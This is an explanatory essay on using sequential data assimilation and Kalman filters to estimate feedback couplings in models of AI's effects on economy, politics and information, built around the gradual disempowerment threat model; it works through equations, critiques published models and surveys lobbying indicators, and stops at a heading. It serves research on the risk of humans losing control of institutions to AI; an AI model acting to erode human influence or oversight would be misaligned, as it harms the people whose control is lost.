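# Sequential data assimilation for models of AI's effects on society

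## What sequential data assimilation does

Sequential data assimilation is a family of methods that keep a running model close to the system it describes. The model produces a forecast, and when a new observation arrives, the method moves the model's estimate towards it by an amount that depends on how uncertain the forecast and the observation are. The next forecast starts from the corrected estimate. Weather services repeat this every few hours, and researchers in epidemiology and ecology have begun to use versions of it. The same methods might also help with the harder problem of modelling AI's effects on society, particularly in estimating how strongly changes in the economy, in politics and in people's sources of information reinforce one another. No published system appears to do this, so the evidence has to come from fields where the methods already have a record, and from a few trials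 on social data.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The question matters because of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humans could lose control of their own institutions without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, because firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to carry them. Kulveit and colleagues give the second reason more weight. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the systems stop needing people, and firms and governments that still rely on humans fall behind their competitors. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen.

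Each loss would also make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and friendlier laws and opinions let them replace more workers. Some obvious remedies only move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it repairs their finances but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that human influence over all three systems could erode together until the loss was effectively irreversible, and that in the worst case people might be unable to secure even basic necessities.

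The paper describes all of this in words, without equations, so any equations attributed to it, for instance in a machine-written summary, come from elsewhere. One of its two figures plots a simplified trajectory in which wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The other is a diagram of arrows between the economy, culture and states. An appendix describes six links, one in each direction between each pair of these systems, but quantifies none of them. Other researchers have written equations for related problems. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), for example, links human cognitive capacity, data quality and AI capability in a loop, but doesn't model the links between the economy, culture and states.

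The argument's conclusion depends on the missing numbers. Suppose lobbying by AI firms shifts policy, and policy speeds up automation. A disturbance fades as it passes round the loop if both effects are weak, and grows if both are strong. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that the links exist, but almost no evidence about which case holds.

### Why history cannot settle the matter

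The links are hard to estimate from past data because the relevant quantities have hardly moved. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US GDP paid to labor has stayed near 60% for over a century, and they write of society's reliance on human work that "we have never seen its absence". Estimating how politics responds when the labor share falls would require data from periods in which it fell a long way.

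An effect is hard to estimate when its supposed cause has varied little. In a simple regression on *n* years of data, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly σ / (s√n), where σ is the scatter in the outcome due to other causes and s is the standard deviation of the supposed cause. If the labor share has varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point where ten would have been informative, the estimate is ten times less precise, and making up the difference would take a hundred times as many years of data. Even a precise estimate would describe only the range that history covered, so an effect measured at labor shares between 58% and 62% is a poor guide to what happens at 30%.

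The future effect may also differ from the past one. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect AI to compete across nearly the whole range of cognitive work, leaving displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to.

History still provides some evidence. Oil states are a partial analogue, since governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. The tobacco industry's long campaign is a case of economic power influencing both policy and culture. Such evidence can support a rough initial guess with a wide margin of error. The natural next step is to revise the guess as data arrive and track how much uncertainty remains. Kulveit and colleagues call for measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate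 decisions that AI systems make, and early-warning indicators for feedback loops. They do not propose a procedure for estimating the strength of a loop from these data, and data assimilation is a candidate.

### The state-space form

The method must strictly separate what is happening in the world, what drives it, and what the statistics show. The **state** is the set of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as the current degree of economic displacement. A **parameter** is a number in the model's equations that governs how the state changes. A **coupling strength**, or coupling, is a parameter that sets how much one part of society changes per year for each unit of another part. For example, if the coupling from the economy to politics were 0.2 (an invented figure), each unit of economic displacement would add 0.2 units a year to the political influence of AI firms.

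Two equations tie these together. In the notation of Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2017), in *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences*, a review of the field, they are:

xₖ = M(xₖ₋₁, λ) + ηₖ

yₖ = H(xₖ) + εₖ

Here xₖ is the state at time k, λ stands for the parameters, and M is the model, which turns one state into the next. The term ηₖ is **process noise**: real changes in the state that the model's equations do not predict, such as the effect of a court ruling or a recession. In the second equation yₖ is the observation, and H is the observation operator, the rule that turns a model state into the number an indicator should show. The term εₖ is **observation error**, the difference between an indicator and the quantity it stands for, which includes sampling error, later revisions and mismatched definitions. (Carrassi and colleagues call η model error and use it more broadly, so that it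 also takes in errors in the parameters and in the numerical scheme. Wrong equations raise problems of their own, and it is clearer to keep them apart from process noise.)

The two kinds of noise can look identical in a chart. If the reported labor share drops by half a point, the true share may have fallen, or the statistical office may have drawn an unusual sample. A real drop carries over into the next state and affects what happens there, while a sampling error has no such effect and will probably disappear in the next release. A data assimilation system splits each surprise between these explanations, based on the analyst's estimates of how large each kind of noise usually is.

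The two equations can describe systems other than the atmosphere. *DAISI* (2025), a methods paper, uses the same form and notes that the model can be a physics-based simulator or a pre-trained generative model. The model could also be a set of equations about lobbying and wages, though its forecasts may not be reliable.

### Forecast, update, repeat

Both noises are random, so the answer at any time is a probability distribution over states and not a single value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives a cycle of two steps:

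Forecast: p(xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₖ | xₖ₋₁) p(xₖ₋₁ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) dxₖ₋₁

Update: p(xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ) ∝ p(yₖ | xₖ) p(xₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The forecast step runs each state the system might have been in forward through the model, adds process noise, and sums the results, weighted by the probability of each starting state. This gives the **prior**, the distribution before the new observation. The update step multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation given each state, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the **posterior**, which is the starting point for the next forecast. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Data Assimilation* (2021) calls this the observation-analysis-forecast cycle. An algorithm that runs the cycle is called a **filter**.

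Filtering is practical because the latest posterior already contains the information from earlier observations, so the filter never has to reprocess old data. Carrassi and colleagues distinguish filtering from smoothing, which uses later observations to re-estimate past states. Smoothing is generally more accurate about the past and suits historical reconstruction, but estimating the current state requires filtering.

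The cycle relies on assumptions that are open to some doubt here. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is less restrictive than it sounds because the state can include any part of the past that still matters. It also assumes that errors at different times are independent, which is doubtful for official statistics, where a mismatched definition produces much the same error every quarter. The cycle also needs a prior to start from. Carrassi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is subjective and can strongly affect the results, sometimes for the worse. With few observations, that influence takes a long time to fade.

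### The update for a single number

The simplest case has one unknown quantity, which the indicator measures directly. Let the forecast be f, with error variance P, and let the observation be y, with error variance R. Suppose that neither error leans systematically in one direction and that the two are independent. The new estimate starts at the forecast and moves some fraction K of the way towards the observation:

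estimate = f + K(y − f)

The difference y − f is the **innovation**, and K is the **gain**. The error of the new estimate is (1 − K) times the forecast error plus K times the observation error, so its variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

The best K makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives −2(1 − K)P + 2KR = 0, and therefore

K = P / (P + R)

The gain is the forecast variance divided by the sum of the forecast variance and the observation error variance. Substituting this into the expression for the variance gives (1 − K)P. This is the scalar form of the Kalman filter. Carrassi and colleagues give the version for many variables, with matrices in place of P and R, and note that it is the exact solution of the Bayesian cycle when the model and the observation operator are linear and all the errors are normally distributed.

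Take an invented index of economic displacement. The model forecasts 1.00, the indicator comes in at 1.10, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each variance is then 0.0025 and the gain is 0.0025 / 0.0050 = 0.5. The estimate moves half of the way, to 1.05. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00125, which is a standard deviation of 0.035. Two sources of equal quality have produced something better than either. With the forecast left as it was and a better or worse indicator, the same observation of 1.10 would have had a different effect:

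| Standard deviation of the observation error | Gain | New estimate | Standard deviation of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.035 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.045 |

The gain at later observations depends on the process noise. Suppose the model predicts no change from one period to the next. If the process noise has a standard deviation of 0.035, the forecast variance climbs back to 0.0025 and the gain stays at 0.5. If the analyst sets the process noise to zero, the gain falls to 1/3 at the second observation, 1/4 at the third, and 1/20 by the nineteenth. By then the estimate is a long-run average, and a real shift in the economy would barely change it.

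The standard deviation of 0.035 also has a weakness: it depends on P and R but not on the observation. If the indicator had been 1.40, the estimate would have been 1.20 with the same standard deviation, even though an innovation of 0.40 is more than five times its expected size of 0.07. Because the calculated uncertainty doesn't increase when the forecast and the observation contradict each other, somebody has to monitor the innovations separately.

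In practice, the quantity of interest is often something no indicator measures, such as a coupling. A filter can still revise its estimate of the coupling along with the state, as long as different values of the coupling lead to different forecasts of something people do measure.

### From the weather to society

Meteorologists were using weighted corrections before the general theory existed. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2014), Bergthorsson and Döös in 1955 started from a first guess of the weather across a map and added statistically weighted differences between that guess and nearby observations. Five years later, Kalman (1960) published the recursive solution now called the Kalman filter in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, and engineers adopted it widely, especially for navigation. A modern weather model has around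 a billion state variables, so its full table of error variances and covariances would have about 10¹⁸ entries. Weather forecasters therefore could not apply the formula directly, and much of the later work in the field has gone into approximations. *A Hierarchical Bayes Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2015) describes meteorology as the field where data assimilation is most advanced.

A model of AI and society with three variables would have a table of only nine entries, so computing power is not the obstacle.

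Even weather forecasters are short of data, with about ten million observations for a billion state variables, according to Carrassi and colleagues. The model makes up the difference by carrying information from places with instruments to places without them, such as the oceans of the Southern Hemisphere. This works because air obeys known physical laws, which give forecasters reliable equations. No comparable law connects the labor share to lobbying expenditure, so a social model will fill gaps in the data with its builders' assumptions.

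Weather data also arrive far more often than social and economic data. Weather centres assimilate new observations every three to six hours. At six-hour intervals, they get as many updates in a day as a quarterly economic series provides in a year. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be checked the next day, so a forecaster who is regularly two degrees too warm will find out within weeks. A claim that AI firms' economic weight will change legislation over the next five years can be tested only once in that time, and the people testing it may disagree about the result.

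People also read forecasts, which can change how they act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios partly on this ground. He argues that people respond to their interpretation of events and that a belief can make itself true, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. He also objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. This is slightly unfair, since they do consider state redistribution and regulation as counterweights and give reasons for expecting both to fall short. Those reasons are not measurements, though, so a model should allow negative couplings as well as reinforcing ones; otherwise its conclusion would be built in.

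Reactions to the forecast itself are harder to handle. Suppose a filter estimates a strong coupling from AI firms' profits to their political influence, and a legislature responds to the forecast by capping their lobbying. Influence then grows more slowly than forecast, the innovations turn negative, and the filter lowers its estimate of the coupling. Yet the original estimate may have been right under the old rules. Weather models don't need a term for this, because a forecast doesn't change a storm's course. A social model would have to include the new law as an input, or the law's effect would be treated as evidence that the original warning was wrong.

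## Writing the model and its starting assumptions

Writing a feedback loop as an equation requires choices that a verbal account leaves open. For example, the claim that profits buy political influence could mean that influence depends on this year's profits or on wealth built up over decades. The influence might fade once the spending stops, or it might last. Each link then needs a number. Modellers measure some of these numbers on the system itself, take some from studies of other systems, and guess the rest. It helps to label each number with its origin, because the guessed ones need the widest priors.

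### Chen's equation for the labor share

The most fully worked example covers only the economy. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a spiral in which firms replace workers with AI, the displaced workers spend less, other firms' sales disappoint, and those firms automate further to protect their margins. The central equation is

ṡ = −d·f − β·π + ρ

where s is the labor share and ṡ its change per year. The first term is displacement: f is the rate at which AI substitutes directly for labor, and d is the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have actually automated. The last term, ρ, is the creation of new tasks that need people. The feedback is in the middle. There π is the shortfall in demand, as a fraction of what firms expected, and the coupling β sets how strongly firms respond to a shortfall by automating.

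Demand depends on the labor share because wage earners spend more of their income than owners of capital do. If m is the fraction of labor income that people spend, Chen sets consumption at [m·s + (1 − m)(1 − s)] times output. The main values have mixed origins:

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Initial labor share, s | 0.56 | Measured (US Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
| Fraction of labor income spent, m | 0.85 | Borrowed from research on household spending |
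| Fraction of capital income spent, 1 − m | 0.15 | Forced by the equation; published estimates are 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Sensitivity of displacement to AI growth, f′ | 0.15 | Borrowed from a study of AI's effect on GDP |
| Ceiling on adoption, d | 0.80 | Borrowed from research on US firms' use of technology |
| Baseline rate of new tasks | 0.002 | Tuned to roughly balance displacement when AI grows slowly |
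| Feedback coefficient, β | 0.30 | "Calibrated" |
| Annual growth of AI capability | 0.05, 0.20 or 0.40 | Scenarios |

Even the measured number depends on how it is defined. Chen's series, which covers nonfarm businesses, has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak, while the share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite has barely changed.

The feedback coefficient has the weakest support, although the spiral depends on it. Chen writes that 0.30 matches how fast the labor share fell in past episodes of rapid automation, but doesn't name the episodes in the main text. A value fitted that way also includes the effects of anything else that was lowering the labor share at the time, such as competition from imports. Chen's regressions don't support the value either, because they concern displacement. Across 22 occupational groups, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed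 to AI. The same was true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the difference between the two periods is not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

### Does the feedback explode?

Chen distinguishes a regime in which the labor share settles at a lower level from an "explosive" one in which it falls to zero in finite time. Which regime occurs depends on whether a small fall in the labor share shrinks or grows, and the paper's formulas are inconsistent on this point.

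If the labor share falls by one percentage point, that income moves from people who spend 85% of it to people who spend 15%, so demand falls by 0.70% of output. If firms expected demand about equal to output and don't revise that expectation, π rises by 0.007. The feedback term then lowers the labor share by another 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 points in a year. In the equation, the deviation therefore grows at a rate of β(2m − 1), or about 21% a year, and faster if β is larger, as the verbal argument implies.

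The growth rate printed in Chen's proof is different:

−[d·f′ − ρ′ + βm]

Here ρ′ is the sensitivity of new-task creation to AI capability. With the table's values, and AI capability indexed at 1, the printed formula gives −(0.120 − 0.002 + 0.255), or about −0.37. Deviations therefore fade, and a larger β makes them fade faster. This means the feedback is stabilising, which contradicts the text around the formula.

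A third formula gives the growth rate of AI capability above which displacement becomes explosive. Without new tasks it is

(1 − βm)/(βm) × f′ = (0.745/0.255) × 0.15 ≈ 0.44

Chen uses the scenario with growth of 0.40 to illustrate the explosive regime, but it lies below this threshold, and including new tasks would raise the threshold further. If β were just above 0.32 instead of 0.30, the scenario would be explosive (still leaving out new tasks). Because such a small change in a tuned coefficient flips the classification, it is weak evidence about the actual economy. Oddly, the threshold rises with f′, so AI that displaced labor more readily would make an explosion less likely. Chen derives the threshold by setting the printed growth rate to zero, but with these values that rate is negative for every positive f′.

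The verbal argument may still hold, but it seems to depend on how quickly firms revise their expectations, which the main equations don't specify. If expected demand closes the gap with actual demand at a rate k per year, and displacement and new tasks stay fixed, the deviation grows at the rate 0.21 − k. Expectations would have to lag by about five years or more for the spiral to sustain itself, so it would not continue if firms revised their sales forecasts every year.

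Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with all the parameters drawn at random. In the median run, new tasks absorb the displacement, but in about 14% of runs demand falls short by more than 30%. Chen compares this with the chance of a major financial crisis in any given decade, which is misleading because no observations entered the calculation. The 14% reflects the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so in data assimilation terms it is a property of the prior. Chen does present the exercise as a stress test, not a forecast, and attaches a list of testable predictions.

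### Skills lost through delegation

Another loop runs between people's abilities and their use of AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people who delegate work to AI lose skill, and that people with less skill delegate more:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human capability, D is the fraction of work delegated and K is the capability of AI, all between 0 and 1. People learn at rate α, but only through the work they still do themselves, and forget at rate β (unrelated to Chen's β). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a skill from almost nothing. Delegation rises with AI's advantage over people, at rate γ, and with peer pressure, δ.

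Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate separately from four studies, using one data point from each. In one, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower on an unassisted exam, which gives −ln(0.83)/4 = 0.047 per session. As they acknowledge, one free parameter can always fit one data point. They also fitted the first equation to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation (D). Because this fit takes D from outside the model, it doesn't test the second equation, which completes the feedback loop. They assumed the peer-pressure value of 0.5.

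The paper's best-known result is an abrupt collapse of human capability once K passes about 0.85. That threshold comes from a simulation of 100 individuals with random noise. In the model's equations, the state in which people keep their skills and delegate nothing stays stable until K reaches 1. The difference matters because Park and colleagues use benchmark scores to put GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at 0.96, between the two values. They call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model's structure and that nobody has yet observed.

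The paper's claim that the loss is practically irreversible is less well supported. According to the supplement, a population starting from zero skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half its capability. Solving the first equation with D = 0 and the paper's α of 0.05 gives about 92 time units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The paper's own sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8 at the same ε.

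### Political reactions can have either sign

When a model includes politics, it is no longer clear whether a coupling should be positive or negative. In *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), workers can revolt. The probability that the regime survives is (w + c)/b, where w is the wage, c the other costs of revolting, and b the reward from a successful revolt, which rises with capital income. Automation shifts income from labor to capital and so makes a revolt more likely, but individual firms ignore this when they automate.

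A state that acts for the owners of capital can respond by holding automation below the market level. If it also redistributes income, it can allow more automation, though still less than the market would produce. If it represses dissent, it prefers more automation than the market would produce. Political reaction therefore slows automation in some cases and speeds it up in others. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a state may start with redistribution and switch to repression as capital accumulates, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very costly. A single constant coupling can't represent that switch. Their results are theoretical, so they show which signs are possible but not how large the effects would be.

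The same choice arises in less formal models. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation in which public awareness and policy restrain AI companies' power. In the interactive version, *AI Power Concentration*, lobbying can neutralise up to 60% of policy. That figure comes from telecoms and finance, where the stated range is 40% to 80%. A range like this could set the width of a prior.

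Jedlička objects more generally that gradual disempowerment scenarios extrapolate trends without specifying the social mechanisms that would sustain or block them. Most of the mechanisms he lists can be written into the model. Countermobilisation, as when displaced professionals organise against AI, is a negative coupling. Lock-in means that a change persists after its cause has gone. Because the United States, the European Union and China differ, each would have its own couplings, and a single global value would average over unlike cases. He also stresses singular events that redirect history, which are harder to include because a model of this kind can represent them only as process noise.

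### The three-variable model

The worked examples in later sections use an invented model, and every number in it is illustrative. It has three indices, each starting at 1: economic displacement (E), the political influence of AI firms (P) and public reliance on AI for information (I). With a prime now marking next year's value, the equations are

E′ = 0.9E + aI

P′ = 0.9P + bE

I′ = 0.9I + cP

and each index also receives process noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. The 0.9 means that a tenth of each index fades every year, for instance as displaced workers find new jobs. Displacement adds to political influence through b, influence adds to reliance on AI through c (perhaps through laxer rules for AI-generated media), and reliance adds to displacement through a.

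To find the growth factor, suppose that all three indices are multiplied by the same number g each year. Then (g − 0.9)E = aI, (g − 0.9)P = bE and (g − 0.9)I = cP. Multiplying the three equations together cancels the indices and leaves (g − 0.9)³ = abc, so

g = 0.9 + (abc)^(1/3)

The loop reinforces itself when g is above 1, which requires the geometric mean of the couplings to exceed 0.10. A strong link can make up for a weak one, but if any coupling is zero the loop is broken and g is 0.9. (With one negative coupling the formula no longer gives the dominant growth factor. If the couplings are 0.10, 0.10 and −0.10, for example, disturbances oscillate and shrink by about 5% a year.)

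Without noise, and with all three couplings equal, each index would follow the same path:

| Each coupling | Growth factor | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.12 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.49 |

After one year the two cases differ by 0.04, which equals the standard deviation of one year's process noise, so even perfect indicators would not separate them quickly.

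The choice of links is an assumption too. This model keeps three of the six links that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a loop through the other three, from culture to politics to the economy and back to culture. If all six had a strength of 0.10, the growth factor would be 1.10 instead of 1.00. The model is also linear, so it has none of the tipping points that *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) derives for human skills.

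### Choosing priors for the couplings

Each coupling has a normal prior with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the odds are even that it lies between 0.08 and 0.12. For a real model, analysts could elicit such numbers by asking experts about consequences, such as how much AI firms' influence would rise if displacement were one unit higher for a year and nothing else changed. Each expert would give a median and a range with even odds of containing the answer. Averaging the experts' whole distributions, not just their medians, keeps their disagreement in the prior. The analysts would then run the model forward from the prior and ask the experts whether they believe the resulting trajectories.

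The question makes sense only if influence is defined. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers one possible definition, based on the size and composition of the smallest groups able to settle a decision. Oil states can then suggest rough magnitudes. According to a researcher quoted by Princeton University, there is strong evidence for single links, such as the effect of resource revenue on the accountability of institutions. How the links interact over time is much harder to establish. That favors eliciting couplings one at a time and using the model to calculate the growth factor.

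The analyst also has to choose how to combine the priors. If the three couplings are independent, the growth factor has a standard deviation of about 0.018 and a roughly 43% chance of exceeding 1. If they are equal, perhaps because weak institutions would make every link stronger, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the chance is 50%. Assuming independence makes the analyst look better informed about the loop than about any of its parts, so that assumption needs its own justification.

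A prior can also rule out a value permanently, because each update multiplies the prior and a probability that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data. Suppose an analyst who considers runaway feedback absurd caps each coupling at 0.09, which limits the growth factor to 0.99. If the true couplings are 0.12, the estimates will gather just below the cap, and the filter will attribute the remaining growth to a run of process noise. More data would only narrow the estimates around values that make the loop fade.

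Leaving a link out of a model has the same effect as fixing its strength at zero in the prior. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026) converts corruption into political power but deliberately omits any effect of power on corruption, so no data could reveal one within that model. The model in Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) omits recovery instead. It multiplies institutional capacity each year by one minus two losses. Sahoo finds that capacity declines under every parameter setting tested, but the equation allows no other outcome.

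A very narrow prior is nearly as bad as an exclusion. If the prior for a coupling has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.005, an independent estimate of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.03 would move the mean only to 0.081. Moving it halfway to 0.12 would take 36 such estimates. The illustrative priors have a similar fault. They give each coupling only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being negative, which all but excludes organised opposition. A model meant for real data would need a wider prior on any coupling that public opposition might turn negative.

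## Choosing indicators for each coupling

The three-variable model has three couplings to estimate: *a*, from reliance on AI to economic displacement; *b*, from displacement to AI firms' political influence; and *c*, from influence to reliance. The table lists the main candidate indicators and the kind of movement in each that would help estimate a coupling.

| Indicator | State it observes | Coupling it could inform | Frequency | What else moves it |
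|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Displacement | *b*: influence rises after the share falls | Quarterly | Recessions, trade, the growth of dominant firms |
| Wages in AI-exposed occupations | Displacement | *a*: wages lag where reliance grew earlier | Yearly | Trends older than generative AI, inflation |
| Employment and job openings in those occupations | Displacement | *a*: openings fall soon after reliance grows | Monthly | Interest rates, the business cycle |
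| AI firms' lobbying filings | Influence | *b*: spending rises after displacement does | Quarterly | Pending bills, export controls, issues other than AI |
| Campaign spending | Influence | *c*: reliance grows faster where AI-backed candidates won | Several filings a year, but a two-year cycle | The election calendar, a few very large donors |
| Surveys on AI for news and answers | Reliance | *c*: reliance grows faster where rules are looser | Usually yearly | Question wording, AI answers inside search engines |
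| AI companies' usage data | Reliance | *a*: jobs disappear first where use is heaviest | Irregular | New models, a changing mix of users |
| Ratings of real conversations | Harmful reliance | *c*: harmful patterns spread after rules loosen | Occasional studies | Classifier errors, who chooses to use the product |

### Why levels say little

In an invented example, displacement stays at 1.00, a tenth of political influence fades each year, and *b* is 0.10. Influence then settles at 1.00. It also settles at 1.00 if a fifth fades each year and *b* is 0.20. An analyst who doesn't know the rate of fading therefore can't tell from that level which coupling is right, even with decades of data. The two cases differ only when something changes. If displacement jumps to 1.50 and stays there, influence reaches 1.05 after one year and 1.20 after five when *b* is 0.10, compared with 1.10 and 1.34 when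 *b* is 0.20.

Two rising series are not much more useful for estimating a coupling than two flat ones. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 14 times its revenue a year earlier. Its lobbying also rose steeply. Revenue may have paid for the lobbying, but better AI models could have produced both the revenue and the political attention that made lobbying worthwhile. In that case, the correlation would be strong even if *b* were zero.

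Timing can help identify a coupling, since a cause should come before its effect. An analyst can test whether adding changes in displacement improves forecasts of influence a year or two later, compared with forecasts based on past influence alone. This test can mislead when companies act in anticipation. A company that expects large profits, or regulation of them, may lobby before the profits arrive, so the effect appears to precede the cause.

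The other difficulty is the small amount of data. Only variation in displacement helps estimate *b*, because the zero point of an index is arbitrary. If process noise is 0.04, as in the three-variable model, and displacement has a standard deviation of 0.05 (also invented), the standard error of *b* from 12 yearly observations is 0.04 / (0.05 × √12), or about 0.23. The prior's standard deviation is 0.03, so the gain is under 2%, and 12 years of perfect measurements would barely move the estimate.

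Comparing places with different exposure to AI increases the number of observations. Data from fifty states over the same 12 years would cut the standard error to about 0.033 and raise the gain to 46%, provided that the states share one coupling and their disturbances are independent. Neither condition would hold exactly. The comparison would also miss anything that affects every state equally, such as the influence AI firms gain by spending nationwide profits on lobbying Congress.

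*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, aims to gather important metrics and news about AI's role in the economy, culture and society. A filter could draw observations from this collection, but public dashboards don't try to estimate how one metric affects another, so the couplings would still have to come from a model of those effects.

### Economic indicators

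The labor share is the natural measure of displacement because it covers the whole economy, but its history differs depending on how it is defined, and it reacts slowly. Chen describes three ways in which AI could lower it: firms lay people off, pay them less, or stop creating new jobs. Layoffs appear in unemployment claims and wage cuts in pay surveys, but a hiring freeze appears only as a lack of job postings. Chen expects hiring freezes to come first, so displacement could be well under way before the standard indicators show it. Job openings in exposed occupations are therefore worth following alongside the labor share.

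The occupational evidence so far provides little information about AI's effect on employment. Besides the wage comparison, Chen compared employment growth between 2019 and 2023 across the same 22 occupational groups. The estimated effect of a one-unit rise in AI exposure was +2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2, which is consistent with effects from about −6 to +11 points. Chen interprets slower wage growth with no clear effect on employment as a sign that displacement starts with pay and hiring, but the employment estimate is too imprecise to support that.

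Any such comparison also depends on how researchers score exposure. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and sectors are vulnerable, so an occupation can count as exposed in one study and sheltered in another. The preprint also suggests a different driver for the link from the economy to politics, arguing that AI's demand for computing power has concentrated capital and so strengthened the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture. If that is right, *b* would respond to investment or profits, which can rise sharply while the labor share stays flat. An analyst who used only the labor share would then underestimate the link.

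### Lobbying and campaign money

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, the latest quarter covered by US filings. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

The growth rate depends heavily on which companies count as AI firms. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Adding Meta to the other three reduces the yearly growth from 61% to about 28%. Meta also lobbies on matters such as privacy, content moderation and digital taxes, and its total doesn't show how much was spent on AI.

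Published totals disagree even for the same three companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, or about $4.4 million together. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. The two sources presumably count different filings or payments. A series that joined the lower figure to POGO's third-quarter total would rise by 70% instead of 23%, and a filter would treat the difference as a real change in spending.

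The series is also short. Anthropic began lobbying only in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its spending then rose in every quarter but one through the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. The series has only a dozen or so points and nearly all of them go up, so it contains few of the reversals that would help separate one cause from another. Possible causes besides revenue include Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration and export controls, which Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists among the company's lobbying topics.

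Lobbying can also be measured by subject instead of by company. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Measuring by subject avoids having to define an AI firm, but the total may include spending by clients that use AI and have no interest in weaker rules for the companies that sell it.

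An index of influence based on lobbying alone would miss most of the money, because campaign spending is far larger than the AI companies' own lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total, dated 29 September, leaves out the last five weeks of the campaign but is still nearly five times the $37 million that the three companies in POGO's figures spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024.

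Spending is an imperfect measure of influence, however. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that AI companies spend so much because the public is demanding regulation. If so, a sharp rise in spending could mean that the companies are losing influence. The companies also want different things, and POGO notes that some favor more oversight. A better measure might record each company's position on each bill and whether the outcome matched it. At least 99 AI-related bills are before the current Congress, but few will be decided in any one year, so the data would accumulate slowly.

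Public opposition also needs an indicator, since it could make a coupling negative. Polls are the obvious source, though their results depend on which question is asked. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, fewer than 0.5% of respondents named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. That share counts only people's top concern, so it could stay near zero even if moderate concern spread widely.

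### Reliance on AI for information

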